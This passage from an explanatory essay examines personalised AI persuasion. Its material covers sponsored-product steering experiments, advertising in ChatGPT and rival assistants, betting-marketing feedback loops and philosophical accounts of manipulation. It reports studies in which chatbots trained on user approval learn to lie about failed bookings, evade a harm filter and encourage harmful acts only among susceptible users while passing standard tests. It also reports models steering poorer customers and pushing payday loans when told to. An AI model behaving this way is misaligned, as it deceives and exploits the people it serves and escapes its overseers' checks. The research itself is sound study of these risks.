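| $200,000 | 93% |

Much of the increase comes from the first step, because a customer with $500 could not afford the sponsored flight, which cost at least $1,200. But the rate kept rising among customers who could afford it. Raising the commission to 20% made little difference.

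The result resembles personalised pricing. Every customer could buy either flight at the same price, but richer customers who followed the advice would buy the expensive one more often. A poor customer might welcome this, and an extra $700 matters less to someone with $200,000. But the benefit depends on the model correctly guessing how rich each customer is. If Ruth wrote like a well-paid accountant, the assistant might recommend the expensive flight to her.

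Poorer customers sometimes got worse treatment. In the test where the customer had already chosen a flight, Llama 4 Maverick, when it reasoned before replying, interrupted 53% of poorer customers with a sponsored alternative, compared with 31% of richer ones. Qwen3 Next showed almost the same gap.

Wu and colleagues also tested how models advise a user in serious financial trouble. They told the models to promote payday lenders, which make expensive short-term loans, but only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never promoted them, while the other nine models did so at least 60% of the time. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted such loans in all 200 trials, and the openly available models did so in 958 of 1,000.

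The replication's figures may be somewhat too high because its software counted any reply that named one of the lenders or contained a phrase such as "payday loan", even if the reply was a warning. The researchers read 30 replies and judged such errors rare, but a sample of 30 could easily miss a problem affecting 5% of replies.

### A short request that removes most of the steering

Maier and colleagues then tested whether customers could protect themselves by adding a sentence to their request. The table shows how often the models still recommended the expensive flight.

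| Addition to the request | Ten openly available models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time, and don't discuss sponsorship | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

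The last request nearly eliminated the steering, whichever model classified the replies. Despite the paper's title, the table may not have caused most of the reduction. The request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked almost as well without a table. Nobody tested a request for a table alone.

A rule about price is also less useful when products differ in other ways. A reader choosing a novel does not simply want the cheapest one, and a model that follows the rule could still steer her through which books it lists and how it describes them.

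Asking for a comparison helps only people who know they need one, and few of the book buyers suspected they were being steered. The researchers did not test this request on the loan question, and argue that someone in financial distress is in no position to compare offers. They favour teaching people to ask for comparisons, and expect price comparison sites to limit how much more a sponsor can charge.

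Companies could instead tell their assistants to put customers first, but this worked less reliably. An instruction to act only in the customer's interest cut GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%. In the original study, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended the expensive flight more often after such an instruction, in many cases over 90% of the time. Companies therefore have to test how their assistants respond to these instructions.

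### How advertising in ChatGPT works

Researchers wrote the sales instructions in all these experiments, so the results do not show that any company runs its assistant that way. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's adverts are labelled, appear separately from its answers and do not influence them. It began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February 2026. They appear below ChatGPT's replies for adults on the Free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go. OpenAI is also testing adverts shown while ChatGPT generates an image.

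OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* lists the data ChatGPT uses to select adverts. It always uses the current conversation and the user's general location and language. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats, its stored memories of the user, and their responses to earlier adverts.

Advertisers can add their own data. In August, OpenAI announced that advertisers could target places and "custom audiences", a term that on other platforms usually means people matched to a customer list. *LiveRamp Expands OpenAI Deal With First-Party Data Targeting* (Osmundson, 2026) describes reported plans by the data company LiveRamp to help advertisers target their existing customers in ChatGPT.

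OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, says that a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" chooses among eligible adverts. The guide does not give the exact formula, but in the usual form of such an auction, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, and the winner pays just enough to beat the runner-up. Suppose a college bids $4 a click with a relevance score of 0.5, and a lender bids $5 with a score of 0.3. The college wins by 2.0 to 1.5 and pays $3 a click, because 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the lender raised its bid to $7, it would win by 2.1 to 2.0, even though its advert is less relevant to the user.

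The system also uses expected outcomes, and advertisers can set it to optimise for purchases or sign-ups. Such predictions helped to produce unequal audiences on Facebook. An outsider would find it hard to measure whether they do the same in ChatGPT using the Facebook method, because that method depends on reports of where an advert's viewers live, whereas the standard reports that OpenAI describes contain only totals, such as views, clicks and purchases.

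OpenAI excludes some people and topics:

- Accounts that belong to someone under 18, according to the user or OpenAI's own prediction, get no adverts.
- Adverts do not appear near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics.
- OpenAI does not accept political advertising.
- Temporary Chats, which do not use or update ChatGPT's memory, contain no adverts.

The help page does not list debt as a sensitive topic, and financial companies can advertise if they meet OpenAI's criteria. Ruth might therefore see a lender's advert when she asks about borrowing with a poor credit record, depending on how OpenAI applies those criteria.

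Users can turn off personalisation, after which adverts depend on the current chat and basic details such as location. They can also delete their advertising data or ask why they are seeing an advert. They can remove adverts altogether by paying for a higher-tier plan or accepting a free version with fewer messages and no image generation. The help page says that personalised adverts are not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

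### OpenAI's promise of independent answers

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company says that adverts run on separate systems, that advertisers cannot change or rank ChatGPT's replies and do not receive users' conversations, and that ChatGPT cannot see an advert unless the user shares it.

If this is accurate, the results for models told to persuade do not apply to ChatGPT's answers. Outsiders could partly check it by asking the same shopping questions from accounts with and without adverts, and comparing how often ChatGPT recommends companies that advertise. A difference would be a reason to investigate, but finding no difference would not rule out a subtler influence on both kinds of account.

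The promise also only prohibits adverts from affecting answers. ChatGPT's answers can still affect adverts, because they are part of the data used to personalise them. If ChatGPT suggests that Ruth could borrow the money for her course, that suggestion becomes part of the context used to select the next advert, and she may see a lender's advert directly below advice to consider a loan. The label separates the advert from the advice, but the advice can still make the advert more persuasive.

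OpenAI is testing business-run agents, called Sponsored Agents, that come closer to the third design. OpenAI says that a person who messages an advertiser through an advert shares only those messages with it. The promise of independence concerns ChatGPT's answers, and a business has reason to want its own agent to sell. Users at least have to click an advert to reach the agent, whereas the book buyers had no reason to think they were talking to a salesperson.

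### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used what people say to its AI assistant to help choose the posts and adverts they see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking may later see adverts for hiking boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation for this purpose, but it did not list money among them. The policy did not initially apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea.

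Adverts shown outside the conversation don't interrupt the assistant's answer, but their connection to the conversation is harder to notice. If Ruth asked Meta's assistant about loans on Monday and saw a lender's advert on Instagram on Thursday, she might not realise that her question had led to the advert.

Google places adverts in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. Maier and colleagues note that Google extended these adverts to desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December 2025.

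Anthropic said in February 2026 that its assistant Claude would remain free of adverts and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The company argued that advertising would give it a reason to look for chances to sell something in conversations where the user only wanted help. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, which removes advertisers' influence but leaves it without advertising revenue to fund the free version.

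## Systems that learn to exploit vulnerable people

In the experiments with sponsored books and flights, someone told the model what to sell. A system that learns from clicks and purchases can start exploiting people without any such instruction, because it repeats whatever earns the most and keeps no record of why it worked.

### How feedback leads to exploitation

Suppose a betting company has 10,000 customers and two messages it can send them. One previews the weekend's football, and the other offers a free bet to anyone who deposits money tonight. About 500 of them often deposit again within an hour of losing, which is a sign of *loss-chasing* (gambling more to win back lost money). The company has never labelled these customers. Its system only stores the times of bets and deposits, sends the two messages at random for a few weeks, and records what the company earns.

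| Message | Average profit per message, customers who redeposit quickly | Average profit per message, everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Football preview | £3 (10% bet, losing £30 each) | £0.50 (5% bet, losing £10 each) |
| Free bet | £20 (40% accept, losing £50 more than the free bet costs) | −£0.10 (10% accept, losing £1 less than the free bet costs) |

Sending everyone the preview would earn £6,250, and sending everyone the free bet would earn £9,050. The system earns the most, £14,750, by sending the free bet only to the 500 and the preview to everyone else. About two thirds of that profit comes from 5% of the customers.

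The marketing team wanted profit, and the system found a pattern in the deposit times that led it to target people with a gambling problem, though nobody at the company chose to do this. The system's records don't show the harm, because money that a customer borrowed to bet looks like any other revenue, and the rent he then fails to pay doesn't appear at all. But once a manager sees the table and leaves the system running, the company can no longer say that it didn't know.

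The company could have the system subtract an amount for the harm a free bet does. The free bet earns £17 more than the preview from each of the 500, so if the system subtracted £20 for every free bet it sent them, it would switch to the preview. But £17 is an average. If the free bet earns £100 more than the preview from the few who lose the most, the system would still send them free bets despite the £20 penalty. Blocking the offers altogether avoids this problem, provided the company can identify the right people.

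### Lasting, passing and created vulnerability

Some people are vulnerable for years, for example because of an addiction or dementia. A long record of their behaviour may reveal this to a company, which can then exploit the vulnerability or put them on a list of people who receive no offers.

Other vulnerabilities pass quickly. Ruth is easier to pressure on the night she searches for a loan than she would be a month later, after a pay rise. A permanent list of vulnerable people would not protect her, because she has no lasting trait that would put her on it. A system that tracks recent searches or the time since a gambler's last loss can still target people at such moments.

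A system can also create the vulnerability it later exploits. A customer who never chased losses may start to do so after months of being offered free bets just after he loses. If the company had checked him for signs of a gambling problem when he joined, it would have found none. Detecting this harm requires estimating how he would have behaved without the offers.

### Cases from courts and company documents

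The most detailed public record concerns Sky Betting and Gaming, a British online betting company. A recovered problem gambler, known in court as RTM, sued the company over its use of his data between 2017 and 2019. He had lost more than £45,000 over ten years, according to Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling*.

He won at trial in 2025. Computer Weekly's *High Court* reports evidence that the company kept about 500 continuously updated data points on each customer. Its marketing team used models of customers' behaviour to monitor its campaigns, in what the judge called "something of a continuous feedback loop". The company's witnesses accepted that some of its most attractive "high-value" customers might also be those most at risk of harm.

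The company had a safeguard that stopped marketing to customers at high risk, but it never identified RTM as one of them. The company's models marked him as high-value, and the safeguard relied on fixed spending thresholds that he could not reach even when he was gambling all the money he could get.

In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (April 2026), the Court of Appeal set aside the ruling against the company. The trial judge had found that RTM's gambling problem impaired his consent to the marketing. The appeal judges held that consent depends on what a person outwardly agreed to and in what circumstances, not on their state of mind. They also found no evidence that cookies, the small files that track people's browsing, had contributed to the marketing he complained about. The company had built its profiles mainly from customers' transactions.

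The case now returns to the High Court, where RTM's claim that the company used his data unfairly is still undecided. The Court of Appeal suggested that using someone's data might be unfair if the company knew, or should have known, that a condition compromised that person's ability to choose, though RTM had not made that argument.

The evidence at trial shows that a company's marketing models can select a problem gambler whom its safety checks miss, but not that the company set out to find such people. Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2024 that it had found no evidence of deliberate targeting of vulnerable gamblers, although its reprimand concerned advertising cookies in early 2023, several years after the events in RTM's case. The trial dealt only with liability, so no court has determined how much of RTM's losses the marketing caused.

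Employees of Epsilon, a large American data broker, knowingly helped fraudsters find likely victims. Epsilon used its clients' sales records and a database of 100 million households to predict who else would respond to a mailing, according to the US Department of Justice's *Epsilon senior executive and sales manager both sentenced for selling data*. Some of the clients were running mail scams, so their sales records listed past victims, and the people who most resembled those victims were likely to fall for the next scam.

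Epsilon admitted that employees knowingly sold such lists to fraudsters between 2008 and 2017, according to The NonProfit Times' *Former Epsilon Execs Indicted On Fraud Charges*. In 2021, the company agreed to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge, including $127.5 million for victims, according to the US Department of Justice's *Marketing Company Agrees to Pay $150 Million for Facilitating Elder Fraud Schemes*. A court later sentenced two former employees to ten and four years in prison.

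The frauds disproportionately affected elderly and other vulnerable people, according to Investment Executive's *Marketing company spun data into elder fraud, DoJ says*. Epsilon's model could have identified them without data on age, because a history of answering deceptive letters could serve as a proxy. The case is strong evidence of real-world harm, but the harm came from a deliberate crime in which the model was used to find new victims.

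Evidence of targeting by emotional state is weaker. In 2017 the newspaper The Australian reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, the company could tell when teenagers felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook replied that it had never used the analysis to target adverts and that the data were anonymous and aggregated. The document shows that employees described such a capability to advertisers, but it does not show that Facebook used anyone's emotional state to target adverts.

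### Profiting from changing what people want

A system that plans ahead can also gain by changing its users, which the betting system did not do. Suppose a video app can show a man gardening videos, which he watches for 5 minutes a day, or angry political videos, which he watches for 3. After three days of political videos, he becomes absorbed and watches them for 8 minutes a day. A system that maximises today's viewing shows him gardening. Over ten days, gardening would bring 50 minutes of viewing and politics 65 (3 × 3 + 7 × 8), so a system that maximises the ten-day total shows him politics from the start.

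*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied this incentive with simulated users. The researchers represented each user's tastes and each item as a direction, like a compass bearing. Engagement was high when the two directions were close, and negative when they were opposed. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable, which let the recommender get more engagement from them.

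In one comparison, a recommender that planned ahead moved nearly all the users away from their original tastes and into one narrow region. A short-sighted recommender, which considered only the next choice, moved them in the same direction, but much less.

To judge such changes, Carroll and colleagues needed a standard for which changes are acceptable. They used two rough ones: the user's original tastes, and the tastes that the user would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They then calculated how engaging the items each user chose would have been to someone with those tastes. The penalised version of the recommender maximised the sum of three scores:

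engagement with current tastes + engagement with original tastes + engagement with tastes after random recommendations.

This penalises a system for engagement that it gets only by changing the user. The table gives the average totals over a series of recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
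| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Planning ahead produced the most engagement, but with items that users would originally have found slightly unappealing. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. The researchers call this reduction slight, but it would probably matter to a company that sells advertising.

A real company cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers trained a model to infer tastes from 7,500 records of past choices and used the model's simulated users to train new recommenders. The penalised recommender had a combined score of 15.52 when judged by the users' true tastes, compared with 3.36 for the unpenalised one. A company with a good enough model of its users could therefore test a recommender for this problem before releasing it.

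That condition is hard to meet because the method requires an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and real tastes also depend on friends, news and beliefs about the world. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system would gain from changing people, so their results do not show how often real recommenders change people.

The standards for acceptable change are also debatable. Penalizing a system for moving people away from their original tastes would discourage it from helping a gambler lose interest in betting. The comparison with random recommendations avoids this problem only if he would have lost interest anyway.

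### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Companies can also train chatbots on user feedback, such as clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below each reply. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training might do. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small open model that already had safety training, and had it talk to users played by other language models, which also rated its replies. After each round, training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

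Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- When a booking tool failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, because in the simulation those who went ahead had a good experience and rated it higher.
- When users wanted encouragement for drug use or violence, it learned to give it.

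In those experiments, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. The researchers then made the therapy-style conversations more realistic by having only some users reward encouragement. These users had background notes implying that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' notes implied that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

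The chatbot gets the highest ratings by telling the two groups apart and encouraging only the 2%. It would lose the approval of the 98% if it encouraged everyone, and of the 2% if it encouraged nobody. The result did not depend on describing the susceptible users as gullible, so other differences between the groups were enough for the chatbot to tell them apart.

This kind of targeting is hard to detect. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target the 2% of users who were susceptible.

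Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A company relying on those tests could have concluded that it had fixed the problem.

The second safeguard used another language model, GPT-4o mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot instead learned to steer users away from booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination, a tactic the filter was less likely to catch.

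Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour, so the result was not limited to one small model. Learning this behaviour did not require long-term planning, since each conversation had only one or two turns. But the researchers simulated all the users and designed them to reward bad behaviour. Real people who depend on a chatbot might be harder to identify, or might not reward harmful encouragement.

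Some evidence from real users came later, in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. This shows that training on approval can go wrong in a widely used product, and that a company's tests can miss the problem. OpenAI did not report that the model had singled out susceptible people.

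### What experiments with people found in 2026

Three experiments from 2026 tested parts of this process on real people, though none trained a system on their responses.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) concerns vulnerability that builds up through use. In the study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the chatbot remembered the earlier conversations, another had a summary of a long personal questionnaire, and a third had no personal data.

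Users of every version felt closer to the chatbot and became more willing to follow its advice as the days passed. Personalisation did not make them feel closer or accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. On the first day, users of a personalised version were less willing to take its advice, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous.

The number of personal facts and feelings people revealed did rise faster with the chatbot that remembered them, although they did not report sharing more. A commercial system could add these disclosures to its profiles, which could help it exploit people. This finding was exploratory, however, and the difference in the average number of disclosures was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

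After the study, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal data were less comfortable asking other people for advice than before. Those who had used the questionnaire version were not. Someone who stops consulting friends has fewer chances to hear that a chatbot's advice is bad, so the system could create a vulnerability in this way. But the study lasted only five days, and it had no group without a chatbot, so repeated questions about advice may have caused part of the change.

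The second experiment concerns people's temporary states. Wei and colleagues gave a chatbot data on participants' heart rate and pupil size, and told them about the sensors only halfway through. Before that, participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive out of 7 when it received the data. Afterwards, the difference was only 0.33 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Knowing about the sensors may have put people on their guard, but the disclosure always came at the same point, so they may also have been tired or used to the chatbot by then. The results also do not clearly show that the disclosure reduced the signals' effect on people's opinions, so a warning might make a chatbot seem less persuasive without making it less influential.

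In a preliminary test, judges found that the chatbot adapted its replies to emotion in nearly every case when it had both the signals and an instruction to use them, but in only 15% of cases when it had the instruction alone. The result does not show that the chatbot read people's emotions correctly. A racing heart can indicate fear, excitement or annoyance, and the researchers treated the signals as ambiguous. The study also did not test whether such a system could exploit someone in distress, because the topics were everyday opinions.

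The largest of the three experiments tested manipulative tactics. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine studies by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their views on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then talked to Gemini 3 Pro or read a set of one-sided information cards.

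The model always had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier fund. In one version, the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, including false urgency and appeals to fear and guilt. In the other, they did not mention such tactics and told it not to deceive people or make up information. In the policy conversations, the tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

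Both versions changed more people's minds about policy than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two, even though one used manipulative tactics more than three times as often. A company that measured its chatbot's influence only by counting such tactics could therefore misjudge it.

In the investment studies, both versions made people more likely than the cards did to switch which fund they preferred and to stake a small bonus on their choice. With the supplements, only the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than the cards did.

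Comparing conversations with cards does not isolate manipulation, because a conversation can also persuade people with good arguments and answers to their questions. The stakes were also low, with an investment bonus of about a dollar. Results in India differed from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test on one population may not predict results in another. The studies also did not specifically recruit vulnerable people.

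Researchers cannot ethically run an experiment to see whether a system can worsen someone's gambling problem, but companies could study records they already have. A betting company could identify customers who closed their accounts because of a gambling problem, then compare the offers it had sent them with those it sent to other customers who had bet similar amounts. If the first group had received more free bets just after losing, the company would have good reason to suspect that its system had learned to exploit them.

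## When personalised influence limits autonomy

A betting company that sends free bets to people who have just lost takes their money, and it may also wrong them by reducing what philosophers call *autonomy*, the capacity to act on reasons and values that one can recognise as one's own. If a gambler wants to stop but deposits again because a message reached him at his weakest moment, he has lost some autonomy even if he wins the bet.

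*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes two conditions for autonomy. *Competency* means being able to think through a choice, form an intention and act on it. *Authenticity* means that a person would, on reflection, endorse the values and goals behind the choice. This doesn't require reflecting every time. Ruth can buy her usual bread without thinking and still act autonomously, as long as she would endorse her reasons if she reflected on them.

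*Is it getting too personal?* (Holmen, 2023) distinguishes *decisional* autonomy, which concerns how people form their goals, from *practical* autonomy, which concerns whether they can pursue them. Holmen takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz the view that practical autonomy requires adequate options to choose from.

Personalisation might therefore limit autonomy in three ways:

- It can influence a decision without the person's knowledge.
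- It can remove options that the person never learns about.
- It can gradually change what a person wants, until she endorses choices she would once have rejected.

### Four test cases

Philosophers disagree about when personalised influence does any of this. Four cases help to show where they differ:

- **The open sales pitch.** A lender's chatbot tells Ruth that it earns money from loans and uses her profile to choose its arguments. It then describes, again and again, how she will feel if she is still in the warehouse in five years. She sees what it is doing and signs anyway.
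- **The hidden reminder.** A health app finds that Ruth takes her blood pressure tablets more often when a message says that most people her age have taken theirs. It sends her this message every evening without telling her why. The claim is true, and she wants to take the tablets.
- **The missing job advert.** An accountancy firm advertises a traineeship that would suit Ruth. The platform predicts that she won't click on the advert and never shows it to her.
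- **The offer timed to distress.** A lender's system infers from Ruth's late-night searches that she is frightened about money. It immediately sends her an accurate offer of an expensive loan.

### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking what was affecting them.

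By this definition the reminder manipulates Ruth because, without her knowledge, it exploits her tendency to follow the crowd. This is so even though she benefits, because the harm is to how she decides, not to the result. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation, for example when it is the only way to save someone's life.

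On this view, the open pitch is not manipulation. Once Ruth knows how the chatbot is trying to influence her, she can allow for it when she decides. But a notice that only labels the message "personalised" would not be enough, because she still would not know that the message plays on her fear of being stuck.

The philosopher Michael Klenk denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In one of Klenk's examples, Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has not planned to have children, sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly why she is getting them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would no longer count as manipulation once the victim noticed it. Whether a car salesman manipulated a customer would then depend on how alert the customer was, and governments might prefer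 to educate the public rather than restrain companies.

Susser and colleagues can partly answer this by saying that a salesman who gets caught can still be blamed for trying to manipulate someone, even though he failed. That answer doesn't cover Zaire, because the adverts worked on her even though she understood them. Her case is realistic, because more than half of the readers in the sponsored-book experiments chose a sponsored book despite labels and a warning.

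Klenk (2021) offers an alternative in *(Online) manipulation: sometimes hidden, always careless*. On this view, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons they have for doing so. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because people took "carelessness" to mean laziness, when many manipulators plan with great care.

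On this account, the pitch is manipulative if the lender chose it only because it sells. The reminder is also manipulative if the app's developers care only about whether Ruth takes her tablets. Klenk suspects that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents manipulate young children, and does not consider it wrong by definition.

The definition may cover nearly every advert that advertising systems choose. A system that picks the advert with the highest predicted conversion rate would pick it whether or not it gave Ruth a reason to enrol. Even a true statement about how many graduates found work would count as manipulation if the system selected it only because it was likely to get clicks. If the definition is this broad, we can't tell whether an advert is harmful just from knowing that it is manipulative.

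It is also unclear who is being indifferent when no person chose the message. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* suggests looking at influence that is not accidental, which can include the influence of recommender systems.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, say that someone manipulates a person if they change her behaviour by undermining her ability to choose the options that advance her goals. One way to do this is to prey on her emotions or biases, which can happen openly because many biases affect even people who know about them. The pitch is therefore manipulative if the repetition overwhelms Ruth's judgement, but not if it only presents good reasons to her forcefully.

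This is the most useful of the three definitions for judging a particular message, since it focuses on what the message does to Ruth's ability to decide. But it is hard to apply, because Ruth may really dread five more years in the warehouse, and that dread is a good reason to train for something else.

### Why the timed offer is wrong

All the main accounts classify the timed offer as manipulation, but for different reasons. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) builds on 1999 work by the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argued that companies would profit by exploiting common biases, such as the tendency to see a price of $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10.

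Calo argues that digital companies can find out which weaknesses a particular person has and reach her when those weaknesses are strongest. One marketing study advised companies to sell beauty products at "prime vulnerability moments" such as Monday mornings, when women supposedly feel less attractive. Calo imagines a man who is trying not to snack and gets a text from a doughnut shop when he is least able to resist. Companies that object to such methods may lose business to competitors that use them.

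In *Manipulation, Privacy, and Choice*, Martin (2022) describes how data companies search pooled records for signs that someone is in financial distress, having a health crisis or fighting an addiction. Advertisers value such information because they can use it to steer people.

Calo objects to a company profiting from an individual's weakness, so his theory would cover the reminder only if the app's owner gained from it. Susser and colleagues object to the lender hiding why the offer arrived when it did. They would condemn a psychiatrist whose adverts appeared to people thought to be depressed only at the times of day when those people felt worst.

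Suppose the lender wrote, "We are contacting you now because you seem frightened about money." The influence would no longer be hidden, so Susser and colleagues would not call it manipulation. Benn and Lazar still could, because fear can impair Ruth's judgement even when she knows the lender is counting on it.

A debt charity could use the same searches to offer Ruth advice at the same hour, so the timing alone doesn't make the lender's offer wrong. Susser and colleagues distinguish influences that exploit a weakness from those that help to correct it, and Klenk would ask whether the charity wanted Ruth to see her reasons. On either account, the charity's offer is easier to defend than the lender's, although Ruth might reasonably object to both of them knowing about her searches.

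### Options that never appear

The missing job advert does not fit any of these definitions. Nobody is trying to change Ruth's mind, and she makes no decision about the traineeship because she does not know it exists.

The platform may not have wronged her. Yeung (2016), in *‘Hypernudge’*, explains that in the liberal tradition people usually cannot object just because someone else's action has left them with fewer options. For example, someone who takes the last seat at a bar does not wrong the people who arrive later and have to stand.

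Holmen adds that adverts don't usually remove options, since an advert for one shampoo leaves all the others on the shelf. Autonomy also can't require full information, because then almost no choice would be autonomous. A personalised advert can even increase someone's autonomy by telling her about a product she had not heard of.

These arguments are more convincing for shampoo adverts than for job adverts. A traineeship has a closing date, and Ruth cannot apply if she doesn't hear about it in time. Holmen accepts that people's beliefs about their options matter, but says nobody has shown that personalised adverts lead people to believe they have no alternatives. Ruth can lose the chance to apply without believing that she has no alternatives.

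If she misses one advert, she probably still has adequate options. The loss is more serious if the same prediction hides most such jobs from her for years. She could search for them herself, but as Yeung notes, people rarely look beyond the first page or two of search results.

Vold and Whittlestone (2019), in *Privacy, Autonomy, and Personalised targeting*, propose comparing what a person sees with what she would have seen if the system had not used her data. The bigger the difference, the stronger the justification the company needs. An auditor could measure this difference, but the comparison is imperfect. Without Ruth's data, the platform might show her mostly car adverts and still leave out the traineeship.

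### Preferences that change over time

A *nudge* is a change in how choices are presented that predictably affects behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing its cost. Yeung compares a speed hump with a navigation app. The hump is fixed and slows ambulances as well as speeding cars, while the app tracks the driver's location and calculates a new route from there if he ignores its advice.

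Yeung calls the second kind of influence a *hypernudge*. The system keeps changing what a person sees in response to her behaviour and to population-wide trends, and it sends the company data to use elsewhere. Each adjustment may be trivial, but people come to understand the world and themselves partly through the technology they use, so over time the company helps shape the person who is choosing. Yeung argues that liberal theorists miss this because they treat people as already formed and ask only whether those people consented.

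Suppose Ruth dislikes debt, and a platform gradually fills her feed with posts about cheerful people who borrowed to pay for courses, because lenders' adverts earn more beside such posts. A year later she thinks borrowing is sensible and takes out a loan. She endorses her reasons for borrowing, so she seems to meet the authenticity condition.

Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and Online Manipulation* that a person can be both manipulated and autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that encourages people to question their habits and live by their own reasons. One user, Cordula, drops several old friends and starts training for a triathlon. She endorses these changes on reflection, yet the app seems to have taken over her life. Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers need evidence that a technology reduces autonomy and cannot infer this from manipulation alone.

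The example is debatable, because Breakthrough deliberately shows Cordula reasons and would hardly count as manipulative by Klenk's later definition. But it still raises a difficulty, because if Cordula endorses her new life, one can ask what led her to endorse it, then whether she endorses that influence too, and so on without end.

Some philosophers respond by looking at how a person acquired her values. If Ruth learned why her feed had changed and felt that the platform had tricked her into liking debt, her new attitude would not be fully her own. If she still thought the loan was a good idea, the attitude probably would be her own. This test is harder to apply to millions of users, most of whom will never find out why their feeds changed.

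### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies each account to the four cases. None of the works discusses exactly these cases, so the answers are inferences from their definitions and arguments.

| Account | Open pitch | Hidden reminder | Missing job advert | Timed offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence that exploits a weakness | Not manipulation if Ruth understands it | Manipulation, possibly justified | Not manipulation | Manipulation |
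| Yeung: continually updated nudges | No liberal objection if she consents, but it may shape her over time | Manipulation, even for a good purpose | Usually no liberal objection, but repeated filtering may shape her | Manipulation |
| Calo: companies that profit from individual weaknesses | Manipulation if it exploits her weakness | Outside the theory unless a company profits | Outside the theory | Manipulation |
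| Benn and Lazar: undermining the power to decide | Manipulation if it overwhelms her judgement | Possibly manipulation, but not serious | A question of who controls people's options | Manipulation, more serious if it is likely to work and the loan is bad |
| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Manipulation if chosen only because it sells | Manipulation if chosen only because it works, but perhaps permissible | Not manipulation | Manipulation |

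The biggest disagreement is over whether persuasion can be manipulative when it is done openly. If manipulation has to be hidden, telling people about it could end it, but otherwise a company could disclose everything and still manipulate them.

### Doesn't all persuasion adapt to its audience?

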